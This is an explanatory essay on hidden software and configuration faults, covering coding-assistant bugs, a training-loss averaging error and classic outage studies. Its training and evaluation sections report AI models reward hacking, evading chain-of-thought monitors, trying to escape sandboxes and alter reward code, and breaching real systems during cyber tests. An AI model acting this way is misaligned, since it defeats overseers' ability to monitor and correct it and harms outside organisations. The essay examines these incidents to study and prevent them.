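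The remaining change contained a bug that could affect only some sessions. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the reasons for its earlier choices are available at each step. Anthropic caches recent conversations to make the next request cheaper, but clears them from the cache after a period of inactivity, so returning to a long conversation was expensive. InfoQ (2026) reported an extreme case given by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user left a 900,000-token conversation for an hour, the next message would use up a significant part of their allowance.

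On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce that cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was meant to drop the old reasoning once, then carry on as usual. The following invented program has the same fault.

```
if minutes since the last message > 60:
    drop_old_reasoning = on
send the conversation, following drop_old_reasoning
```

After one long break, the setting stayed on, and every later request kept only the latest piece of reasoning until the user restarted the program. Claude kept working, but increasingly without any record of why it had chosen its approach, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Dropping reasoning on each request also meant that the cache no longer matched the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected, although the change was meant to reduce their usage.

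The bug got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that lasts a few minutes never reaches the one-hour condition unless the developers fake the clock. Even then, the first message after the break would have looked right, because the software was meant to drop the reasoning at that point. A tester had to send at least one more message to see the fault.

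Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to find. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the program queues messages. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, and it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. The workaround of 2024 had also hidden a fault, though it was made for another purpose. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the bug went out.

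Willison (2026), commenting on Anthropic's account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted that two months of complaints were based on real problems. He singled out the idle-session bug.

Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty changes. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the other relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew these changes contained a bug, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code. A simpler remedy was to have more of its staff use the exact public version. OpenAI had all its employees do the same during its Codex investigation in October 2025.

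### Small faults in Codex, and a crash for comparison

That inquiry found no single large cause. One of the smaller causes was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits which tokens can be chosen so that the output fits a required format. The bug could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence, for instance from English to Korean, and OpenAI estimated that it affected under 0.25% of sessions. Engineers also reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model. They found two extra line breaks in each request and concluded that these were harmless.

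OpenAI's team apparently missed at least one fault despite searching hard for a week. johnzfitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traces it to a security step that OpenAI added to the released versions of Codex on 1 October 2025, a month before the company published its findings. He reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026. OpenAI's repair is dated the next day, 100 days after the faulty release. This is the finder's own account.

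Crashes are easier to investigate, even when the bug is much stranger. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a system that ChatGPT uses to search data. One cause was a bug more than 18 years old in GNU libunwind, a widely used library that helps programs recover from errors. During each recovery, the library relied on memory for about a hundred picoseconds after releasing it. If the operating system interrupted the program during that time, it could overwrite the memory and crash the program.

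Rockset interrupts itself every few milliseconds to measure processor use. Earlier in 2026, engineers had made a small change to the code that handles these interruptions, which made it use slightly more memory. Bronson's team saw none of these crashes before that change, and they became frequent only when the load rose. He estimates that each recovery has about a one in 100 million chance of ending in a crash. An overloaded machine may go through 10,000 recoveries a second, so it would crash roughly every three hours.

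The team was at first as confused as Anthropic had been, and for a similar reason. A single defective computer was causing crashes that resembled those from the other fault, so the team treated the two faults as one. Each crash had left a core dump, a copy of the program's memory at that moment. The engineers had ChatGPT write a script to sort a year's worth of these files, and the results immediately showed that the two groups of crashes differed in where and when they happened.

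A poor answer from a model doesn't produce a core dump, as a crash can. For Codex, OpenAI's closest substitute was an improved feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation through the company's systems to the hardware that had produced it. They used it to work through more than 100 reports a day.

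## Training and evaluation pipelines: configuration faults that stop nothing

OpenAI could trace a bad answer from Codex because a user had complained about it, but a model still in training has no customers to complain. The software that trains and tests models can run with a wrong setting from start to finish and still deliver a model or a test score. In 2024 developers showed that a common way of saving memory had been distorting training in many programs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their scoring software had received text that they meant to keep out of the scoring. Anthropic also disclosed that a test environment meant to be offline was connected to the internet.

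### The warning of 2015

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that prediction systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They borrowed the term "technical debt", which means the extra work that shortcuts in software cause later. They listed configuration as one of the risks specific to machine learning.

Sculley and colleagues also warned about dead experimental code paths. A team tries an idea by adding a conditional branch to the live program, then leaves it there when the experiment ends. They wrote that these branches make it harder to keep a system compatible with its older versions and increase the program's complexity exponentially. They advised teams to review the branches periodically and remove what they could. KDnuggets' *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which summarizes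 an earlier version of the paper, adds that accidentally selecting the wrong branch could be disastrous without causing any compile-time or runtime error.

KDnuggets writes that the researchers used Knight Capital as their example. Knight fits the general warning about old code branches, but the SEC's findings don't show that Power Peg was ever an experiment. Knight's staff also saw the unwanted positions as soon as the market opened. The faults that engineers have since found in language model training were much harder to notice, and most were in code that was in regular use.

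### Faults that run without anyone seeing them

A fault does not have to be dormant to stay hidden. It can also run all day without anyone having a way of seeing its effect. The formula for staged rollouts covers both cases if it gets one more term. Let p again be the probability that one request, or now one step of training, runs into the fault, and let q be the probability that somebody notices when that happens. N independent steps then reveal the fault with probability

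1 − (1 − pq)^N.

For the shop's heavy-parcel line, p was zero until the shop listed a stove. For an error in every step of a training run, p is one, but q may be almost zero. A long clean record means little in either case. Engineers can find a dormant fault by running the unused path on purpose, but to find a fault that is already running, they need a measurement that would come out differently without it.

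In training, q is low partly because the program rarely crashes. It measures how badly the model predicted each token in a piece of text, then adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. If the measurement is slightly wrong, the adjustments are slightly wrong, but the model still improves. Cloudflare discovered its oversized feature file because the file exceeded a limit, whereas a training program given the same duplicated features might simply have learned from them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point. Training tends to compensate for many of its own faults, which hides them but may still leave the model worse.

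A company may use a particular combination of data, model size and settings only once, so it has no earlier results that would make a strange one stand out. It also has no correct version of the finished model to compare with. Anthropic could check its sampling code against an ordinary processor, but if a new model is weaker than its makers hoped, the cause may be a bug, the data or the method. The direct way to find out is to train the model again.

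### An average that counted some tokens nine times

Training on many texts at once can take more memory than a chip has. Gradient accumulation avoids this by processing the texts in small groups, adding up the corrections from each group, and changing the model's weights only at the end. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a manual page for a widely used software library, gives the example of four groups of eight texts, which should act like one batch of 32.

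*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), an October 2024 announcement from the training-software maker Unsloth, reported that training programs were calculating the loss incorrectly. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a token. The programs averaged the loss within each group and then averaged those averages. The following invented example has two groups of unequal length.

| Group | Tokens | Average loss per token | Total loss |
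|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Long texts | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Both together | 100 | 1.1 | 110 |

The correct average is 110/100, or 1.1, but averaging the two group averages gives (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5. The correct calculation gives every token a weight of 1%. The faulty one gives each token in the short group 5% and each token in the long group about 0.56%, a ratio of nine to one. The same weights apply to the corrections, so the model learns too much from the short texts and too little from the long ones.

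For k groups with token counts n₁ to nₖ and average losses m₁ to mₖ, the two calculations are

faulty = (m₁ + … + mₖ) / k

correct = (n₁m₁ + … + nₖmₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ).

The shortcut gives the correct result whenever all the groups have the same number of tokens, so a developer who tested the code on texts of equal length would have found nothing wrong. It also works for a program that labels pictures, because each picture has exactly one answer. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024) explains that the error arises in models that generate text, because the pieces of text differ in length.

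The size of the error depends on how length and loss vary together. The correct result minus the faulty one equals the covariance of n and m divided by the average n. In the example, the average of n × m is 55 and the product of the two averages is 50 × 1.5 = 75, so the covariance is −20 and the gap is −20/50 = −0.4. If short texts are usually harder to predict, the faulty loss is too high.

Most training frameworks had the fault, according to muellerzr. A run with groups of equal size would have been unaffected, so Daniel and Michael went too far in calling the fault universal and saying that it harmed everyone's training. Unsloth was also announcing a fix in its own product. They were right that the fault also affects large runs that divide the work among many chips. Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* describes one chip with 900 tokens and another with 100, where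 a plain average again makes each token on the second chip count nine times as much.

Plushcap, an aggregator that summarised Unsloth's post, dates the first report of the problem to 2021, about three years before the general repair. If that is right, the public knew of the fault for much of the time it was running. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published the day after Unsloth's post, credits the user @bnjmn_marie with the initial report and traces the error in Hugging Face's library to each model's default loss function.

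The fault came to light because turning gradient accumulation on or off changed the loss, which should have stayed the same. The developers could detect it without knowing the correct loss, by using texts of different lengths to compare two settings that should give equal results. This comparison does not show how much the error had harmed models that were already trained, because measuring that would require training them again.

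### Reasoning that the scoring software could read

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. Each task has an environment, which includes the files and tools the model may use, and reward code that scores the attempt. Sometimes the reward code calls a grader, another language model that scores the attempt. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer.

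Developers use a model's reasoning to look for bad behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may contain things that training rewards the model for keeping out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. In OpenAI's experiments, monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors that also read its reasoning.

The method depends on keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward code's input. Suppose a model has to repair a program until its tests pass. In one attempt it writes "I'll change the test instead" and does so, and a grader that reads this gives it a low score. In another attempt it changes the test without saying so, and the grader gives it a high score because the tests pass and the reasoning doesn't reveal the change. After many such attempts, the model may still cheat, but it will have stopped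 mentioning it in its reasoning.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at tasks). The error occurred only in graphical-interface tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which score text by how much people would like it. Reward code that only ran a set of tests probably ignored it.

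This was at least Anthropic's second such technical error. A smaller one had exposed under 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, according to Redwood Research. Anthropic had also exposed some of Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because its staff had not decided whether to avoid this.

OpenAI made a similar disclosure later in 2026. Redwood Research, which had seen an early draft, examined it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the fault by building a program to detect such exposure and running it on records of past training.

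### What a hundred random checks would have found

Redwood Research argues that somebody who read 100 random samples of what Anthropic's reward code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this if the reader knows that the samples should not contain reasoning. In that case q is one, and the chance of catching the error in 100 samples depends only on the share of samples affected.

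| Fault | Share affected | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| Earlier fault in Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 0.01% | at most 1% | at least 30,000 |

Redwood Research also proposes an automatic test similar to the gradient-accumulation comparison. Engineers would change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and score the attempt again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code can read the reasoning. A program can run this test on far more than 100 attempts. Redwood estimates that one person should have been able to notice the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process for catching such environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

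Those estimates come from outsiders who knew what had gone wrong. Redwood calls its own account of the cause wild speculation. Redwood suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. The smaller fault in Opus 4.6 should still have prompted a wider search, as Knight's 2011 test-data accident should have.

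### Whether the exposure changed the models

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. But in a test where a model has to carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in attempts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so the rise may be unrelated to the error.

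A commenter on Redwood's post wondered whether the model might control its reasoning better on programming tasks, which the error did not affect, than on the kinds of task where its reasoning was exposed. If the error taught the model to leave things out, better control on the exposed tasks seems more likely. Comparing the two would take little work. The comparison could miss a change that had spread to every kind of task, but clearly better control on the exposed tasks would be the best evidence of harm available without retraining the model.

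OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score for monitorability, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, relying instead on the score having stayed fairly constant through the affected stages and on graders having given similar marks with and without the reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that a substantial effect was unlikely, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure had raised about releasing the models.

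Some doubt remains about rare events. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts the model wrote that it wanted power for itself, and the grader marked it down each time. The average marks and the monitorability score would hardly change, but the model might learn to omit such remarks. The reviewer estimates that this would involve 1.5 attempts in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The argument still holds after this correction, though it involves a tenth as much training. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, about 150 million tokens would still have trained the model to omit them.

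The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such remarks at around 3%. He also warns against focusing only on this error, because companies train new models partly on text from older ones, and a new model can inherit an older one's habits of leaving things out. Cloudflare could end an outage by restoring an old file, but a company that corrects its reward code still has the model that the faulty code produced, and may use that model's output to train the next.

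On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement-learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI's long-term aspiration is for these to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. Such a document gives engineers a set time to check what the graders receive, but only if it requires that check. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company measures monitorability during training and again before release.

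### Faulty training environments, and a model that finds the gap

An environment's reward code can also have dormant paths. This invented example scores a list of answers.

```
wrong = 0
for each answer the model submitted:
    if the answer is incorrect:
        wrong = wrong + 1
if wrong is 0:
    reward = 1
else:
    reward = 0
```

The code gives correct lists a reward and incorrect ones nothing, so it passes the obvious tests. But if the model submits an empty list, the loop never runs, `wrong` stays at 0 and the model gets full marks. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is empty at first, perhaps because the model ran out of time. Since empty submissions earn a reward, training makes them more frequent with every round. The trigger arrived by chance in the Google and Fastly outages, whereas reinforcement learning itself raises the trigger's probability, p, until the model uses the untested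 path more than any other.

Researchers call this reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of it while training Mythos Preview. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that the model had learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave it higher marks for them. It also wrote comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. Because Anthropic noticed the problem early, it only had to go back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and change the environment before continuing.

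That spring Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on changes to the environments it used in real training, and reviewed them all. More than 10% had a problem, such as an opening for reward hacking, a broken task or a wrong setting, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). Automated warnings had already pointed to some of these, but Xataka says human reviewers had dismissed them as false alarms. Knight's staff likewise failed to act on 97 automated emails.

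Anthropic also monitors the attempts themselves during training, and has tested a key part of this monitoring on known examples of reward hacking. That part caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. It did less well on two kinds that look like ordinary work: completing only the part of a task that would earn marks, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepted it. The test is useful because it measures q directly, though only for kinds of cheating that the testers already knew about.

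To test how such environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. ITmedia reports that in simulations this model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward code. Neither the same model before that training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparable behaviour. Anthropic had picked all 80 environments for this flaw, so the experiment does not show that the faults in ordinary training had the same effect. Fortune (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have named their training environments as one source of their models' misbehaviour that summer.

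### An evaluation with an open connection

Companies test what a model could do in a cyberattack by giving it practice targets in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration inside an environment run by another organisation. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest took place up to four months before the disclosure.

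The instructions made the wrong setting more dangerous. ITmedia reports that they told the models they had no internet access when they did, and that some made-up targets had the same names as real websites. A model that came across a real site therefore had some reason to think it was part of the exercise. Anthropic's early analysis also found fault with the models, which tended to explain away evidence that contradicted their first assumption and took reckless steps to finish a task.

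Unlike the averaging error, the open connection was a dormant fault. It had no effect on tests in which the model stayed among the practice targets. Like the processor limit that Cloudflare was missing in 2019, the sandbox was a safeguard whose absence mattered only when something happened that it would have stopped. A more capable or more persistent model is more likely to go beyond the practice targets, so an environment that caused no problems with older models could fail with a newer one even though nobody had changed it.

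This fault would have been easy to find beforehand. Somebody could have tried to open an outside web page from within the sandbox and stopped the evaluation if the page loaded. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the sandbox before they start and to state the permitted targets and network limits in the model's instructions, according to ITmedia. It has also added a program that watches for attempts to leave the environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic said it should not have relied on a single layer of defence.

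An incident in August had a different cause. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, as Anthropic notes, so a check of the network settings would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandbox and reach the internet. This regularly tests the sandbox against the kind of model it has to contain. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of how badly its models might behave. The company has added a practice task that is deliberately misconfigured and cannot be solved using only the permitted targets, to test what a model does when the people who set up its environment have made a mistake.

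## How common such faults are and whether they can be found first

The outages described earlier are well known because they did great damage and somebody published an explanation, so they cannot be used to estimate how common dormant faults are. Larger studies of failures are more useful, although they do not count dormant faults separately. The closest figures come from two studies of widely used server software. In one, about one in six serious failures involved turning on a valid feature that may have been rarely used. In the other, a fifth of the settings meant for emergencies could contain an error that would stay hidden until an emergency.

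### What public reports of outages can count

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, gathered news stories and postmortems about 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. They could not find a cause for 355 of the outages, about 60%.

The researchers gave each of the 242 outages with a known cause one or more labels, 340 in all. The most common were upgrades (54), network failures (52), software bugs (51) and configuration (34). The researchers' figure of 16% for upgrades is a share of the labels, but upgrades played a part in 22% of these outages. A 2014 outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud needed four labels. During an upgrade, an operator mistakenly changed the configuration across the whole infrastructure, which exposed bugs in the storage servers. The labels don't show that the bugs were there beforehand.

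Gunawi and colleagues also asked why services with spare equipment still went down. They found that a backup helps only if the system detects the failure and switches over correctly, and the backup itself works. Failures at each of these points had led to outages. All three depend on code or equipment that may do nothing on an ordinary day.

Newer collections are larger but don't settle how common dormant faults are. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) brings together 950 incident reports from five cloud systems, with 911 root causes. Its categories, such as configuration errors, software bugs and cascading failures, don't separate old faults from new ones. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers 11 empirical studies of failures, lists slow diagnosis, complex dependencies, faulty automation and architectural debt as their main findings. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 700 faults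 for testing AI agents that maintain online services, includes a class of latent defects that a feature flag turns on. But the faults were created for the test, so they can't be used to estimate how often such defects occur in practice.

Public reports also cover only a small part of what goes wrong. About half of the 32 services averaged at least three publicly reported outages a year. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) counts 156 high-severity incidents inside a single AI service in three months, or 1.7 a day. The two definitions differ, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) points out that cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation, whereas cars have public bodies that assess them.

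The events that trigger these faults are usually ordinary. In *Verizon outage report predictions*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein (2026) reports that the last four major telecoms outages he had read about all involved planned maintenance, though his source for one was a Reddit post. He adds that maintenance probably happens all the time, so the pattern does not show that any one piece of maintenance is dangerous.

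### Code that runs only after an error

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 severe failures in five open-source systems for storing and processing data, choosing about 40 at random from each system's bug reports. Because the systems were open source, the researchers could read the code as well as the logs and discussions. They also reproduced 73 of the failures.

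In 23% of the 198 failures, a configuration change was one of the necessary events. Only 30% of those changes were mistakes. Most of the rest were valid changes that turned on features which may have been rarely used, much as the shop manager did with `old_carrier`. They account for about 16% of all the failures. This figure is rough because bug reports leave out many configuration problems, and the researchers therefore drew no conclusions about how common each kind of fault is. They also did not study how old the faulty code was.

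They called 48 of the failures catastrophic because these cut off all or most users or lost most of their data. Their main result was that in 92% of these, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

| What was wrong in the 48 catastrophic failures | Share |
|---|---|
| The program ignored the error, or only wrote it to a log | 25% |
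| The program shut everything down after too wide a range of errors | 8% |
| The error-handling code contained a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| The error-handling code was wrong in a way that running it once would have shown | 23% |
| The error-handling code had a more complex fault | 34% |
| Error handling was not to blame | 8% |

The second row includes a failure in HDFS, which spreads files over many storage servers. Each storage server registers with a master server roughly as follows.

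```
try:
    register with the master server
if any error occurs:
    shut down
```

The programmers meant a storage server to shut down only if its software version was wrong. But their code caught every kind of error, so a brief fault in the master server shut down all the storage servers.

The first four rows add up to 58%, the share of failures that the researchers say simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented. With only 48 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. The result still fits the earlier cases well, since error-handling code is often dormant.

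Most of the 198 failures were easy to reproduce. Three machines were enough for 98% of them, and a unit test, which runs a small part of a program, could reproduce 77%. Finding them beforehand is harder, because a tester who doesn't know the sequence of events that triggers a failure may need a great many tests. Most of the failures needed two or more events, usually in a particular order. Nine broad kinds of event give only 729 ordered sequences of three, but many of the events also had to meet specific conditions, such as writing to one particular block of data.

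The researchers therefore suggest starting from the error-handling code and working out which test would reach it. They also wrote a program, Aspirator, that looks for the patterns in the first three rows of the table without running the software. It checked each of nine widely used systems in less than 15 seconds and reported 121 bugs, 379 doubtful practices and 115 false alarms. Yuan and colleagues sent 171 of these reports to the developers, who had confirmed or fixed 143 by the time of publication and rejected 17.

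One of the bugs was in HBase, a database. Its code created a time range from a moment `t` to `t + 1` and ignored any error, with the comment "Will never happen". Creating the range raises an error if its end comes before its start. This happens when `t` is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest whole number the program can store, because adding 1 to it gives a negative number. Ignoring the error could lose data, and the developers fixed the bug.

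Aspirator's developers then ran the tool on its own code and found five empty error handlers, which they had added so that the program would compile.

### Settings that nobody reads until something breaks

A configuration value can go unread in the same way. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) examined customers' configuration problems at an unnamed large US storage company. Errors that the system did not detect at start-up made up 48% of all the problems but 75% of the most severe ones. These errors took about 30% longer to diagnose on average.

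The researchers then studied 182 settings for backup, recovery and similar functions in six widely used server programs. For 37 of them, or 20%, the program neither used the value at start-up nor checked it fully. They confirmed this by putting a wrong value in each setting and creating the conditions in which the program would use it. The share ranged from 5% in the database MySQL to 39% in HDFS.

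HDFS has a standby for its master server. To switch to it, HDFS reads a login key from a file whose location is set in the configuration. If somebody has mistyped the location, the system runs normally until the master server fails. Then the switch fails too, and the whole service stops.

Their remedy is a tool called PCHECK, which makes the program try out each value when it starts. The steps are as follows.

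1. The developers describe how their program reads its settings and mark where start-up ends. This took fewer than ten lines for five of the six programs and 31 for MySQL.
2. PCHECK follows each value through the source code and copies the instructions that use it. It leaves out the condition that normally leads to them, such as "if the master server has failed".
3. It works out the other values those instructions need. If one will not exist until later, because it comes from a user's request, for example, PCHECK drops that instruction and the ones after it.
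4. It replaces actions that would change anything. Instead of opening a file, for example, the copy checks that the file exists and that the program has permission to use it.
5. The copied instructions run at the end of start-up, before the program serves anyone, and report any error.

For the login key, the copy would look for the file at the mistyped location and report it missing, without anyone having to break the master server.

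In a trial, PCHECK caught 44 of 58 errors (76%). The researchers had designed it with 37 of these errors in mind, but it also caught 15 of the 21 errors that had caused failures for real users. Its checks took less than a second per program.

Xu and colleagues also ran the checks on 830 configuration files from mailing lists and help forums, and report 282 true errors and three false alarms. However, 188 of the errors depended on the test machine. For example, a file location that did not exist there was probably correct on the owner's computer. The other 94 errors did not depend on the machine, but the owners may have posted those files because something was already wrong.

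PCHECK would not have stopped Knight's losses. It does not check values that only choose between two valid paths, because neither choice produces an error when the program reads it. Turning `old_carrier` on is a valid choice, and the fault is in the code it enables. PCHECK also has difficulty detecting unreachable email addresses, so it would probably miss the shop's closed mailbox.

A valid setting can also do harm by slowing a system down, as Cloudflare's regular expression did in 2019. In *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration*, Hu, Huang and Huang (2020) write that earlier tools looked for invalid settings and missed valid ones that cause unexpectedly poor performance. Their method uses symbolic execution, which explores many paths through a program at once by treating its inputs as unknowns.

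### Deleting code that nobody runs

Deleting old code would remove any dormant fault in it without anyone having to find the fault, but somebody has to know that the code is no longer needed. A tool that searches for unreferenced code would miss the shop's old-carrier line, because the flag above it still refers to it. It would probably have missed Power Peg too, since a flag could still start it.

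Recording which code runs gives a different answer. It would correctly mark the old-carrier line for deletion after three years without use, but it would also mark the heavy-parcel surcharge, which the shop will need when it sells stoves, and the 100-euro guard.

In the study of emergency settings, the six programs did not use 43 of the 182 settings during start-up. Many of these would probably also appear unused in records from a month without failures, and a team that deleted them would lose part of its backup or recovery system. Turning code off for a while before deleting it does not help in such cases, because its absence causes no problems until there is an emergency.

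The best evidence about whether code is still needed is therefore its intended purpose, which its developers know best when they write it. That is why arc42's advice to set a removal date when creating a flag is useful. Removing code also needs care. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up task began to delete every customer's addresses, and Anthropic's engineers exposed a hidden bug when they removed a workaround they thought they no longer needed.

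### Checks that go out of date

Even a thorough check may hold only for the version that engineers checked. In October 2025 Amazon's cloud business had an outage that began with a race condition in DynamoDB, its database service. A race condition is a fault that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order. Engineers afterwards wrote a formal model, a precise description of the system that a computer can check for such orderings. According to Hochstein, who summarises a talk by Amazon's Craig Howard, the model showed that the original design was sound and that later small changes had introduced the race. A formal check at the design stage would therefore have passed.

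Amazon's engineers used an AI tool to check whether the model matched the code. If that works reliably, a team could repeat the check after each change, which has usually been too much work by hand. Hochstein says this gives him some hope.

In the earlier cases, AI systems helped only after trouble had begun. ChatGPT wrote a script to sort OpenAI's crash files, and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the change behind the idle-session bug. Neither case tested whether an AI system could find a dormant fault that nobody suspected.

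### The dispute over hindsight

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented Knight's losses. Investigators often explain failures this way. After a 2024 outage at AT&T, the US telecoms regulator cited a configuration error, missing peer review, inadequate testing and several other failings, in a passage that Hochstein quotes.

He thinks that such lists explain little. He argues that software in use is full of defects, most of which will never cause an outage. Since the defects are also there when systems run normally, a defect alone cannot explain an outage. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), he adds that any change carries some risk and that engineers cannot treat every change as dangerous. He would rather investigators asked how people normally do the work and why their decisions made sense at the time.

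Aspirator's results support him on the number of defects. It found 121 bugs in nine systems in daily use, and nobody knows how many would ever have caused a failure. But the results also show that a check can be quick. Reading its 615 warnings at ten minutes each would take about 103 hours, or under 12 hours per system. Testing every error handler would take longer. HDFS had 2,652, and at half an hour each, testing them would take one engineer about eight months. That is a lot of work for a small team, but not much for software that large companies depend on.

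The same results weaken the objection that such checks are obvious only afterwards. The researchers took their three rules from old failures, but when they applied them to newer software, 66 of the 121 bugs were in five systems whose failures had not been used to write the rules. General rules drawn from one system's failures, such as "do not ignore errors", can therefore find faults in another. The objection still holds for a check that makes sense only to someone who already knows the fault, such as comparing the two particular counts that CrowdStrike had got wrong.

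His argument also does not imply that fixing defects is a poor use of time. A defect may need other conditions before it does harm, but without the defect that particular outage would not have happened. Cloudflare's 2019 list of causes included several such defects. His argument is stronger against naming one root cause, because choosing one from several causes is largely arbitrary.

An outage at the Australian telecoms company Optus in September 2025 is a harder test of whether such faults can be found first. Engineers from its contractor, Nokia, were upgrading 18 firewalls and had finished 15 without trouble. An engineer isolated the sixteenth as a precaution before upgrading it, but nobody had diverted its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls. For almost 14 hours, about 75% of emergency calls from the affected regions failed.

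An independent review listed ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and discipline. Hochstein replies that none of the ten was a failure to follow a process. This is overstated, because the first item on the list is that engineers missed meetings about the effects of the work. He is more convincing about the checks. Three people had reviewed the procedure without noticing the missing step. After the upgrade, engineers looked at the call figures and did not see that failures were rising. Two alarms also went off, but Nokia's staff took them for a side effect of the work. Having a second person check would not have been a new safeguard, because Optus and Nokia already had several such checks. An automatic alarm for each region would probably have worked better, because Optus monitored emergency calls only nationally.

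Earlier attempts to make the system safer had also added to the problem. Optus had cut the time a phone kept trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10 because one phone model could not reconnect after a failed call. The review found no other significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls.

The 2022 outage at the Canadian company Rogers, which cut off internet, telephone and emergency calls, supports the regulators' side better. Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. It rated the first phase as high risk, but its assessment method took earlier successes into account, and by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to "low". In that phase, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers, and the routers crashed within minutes.

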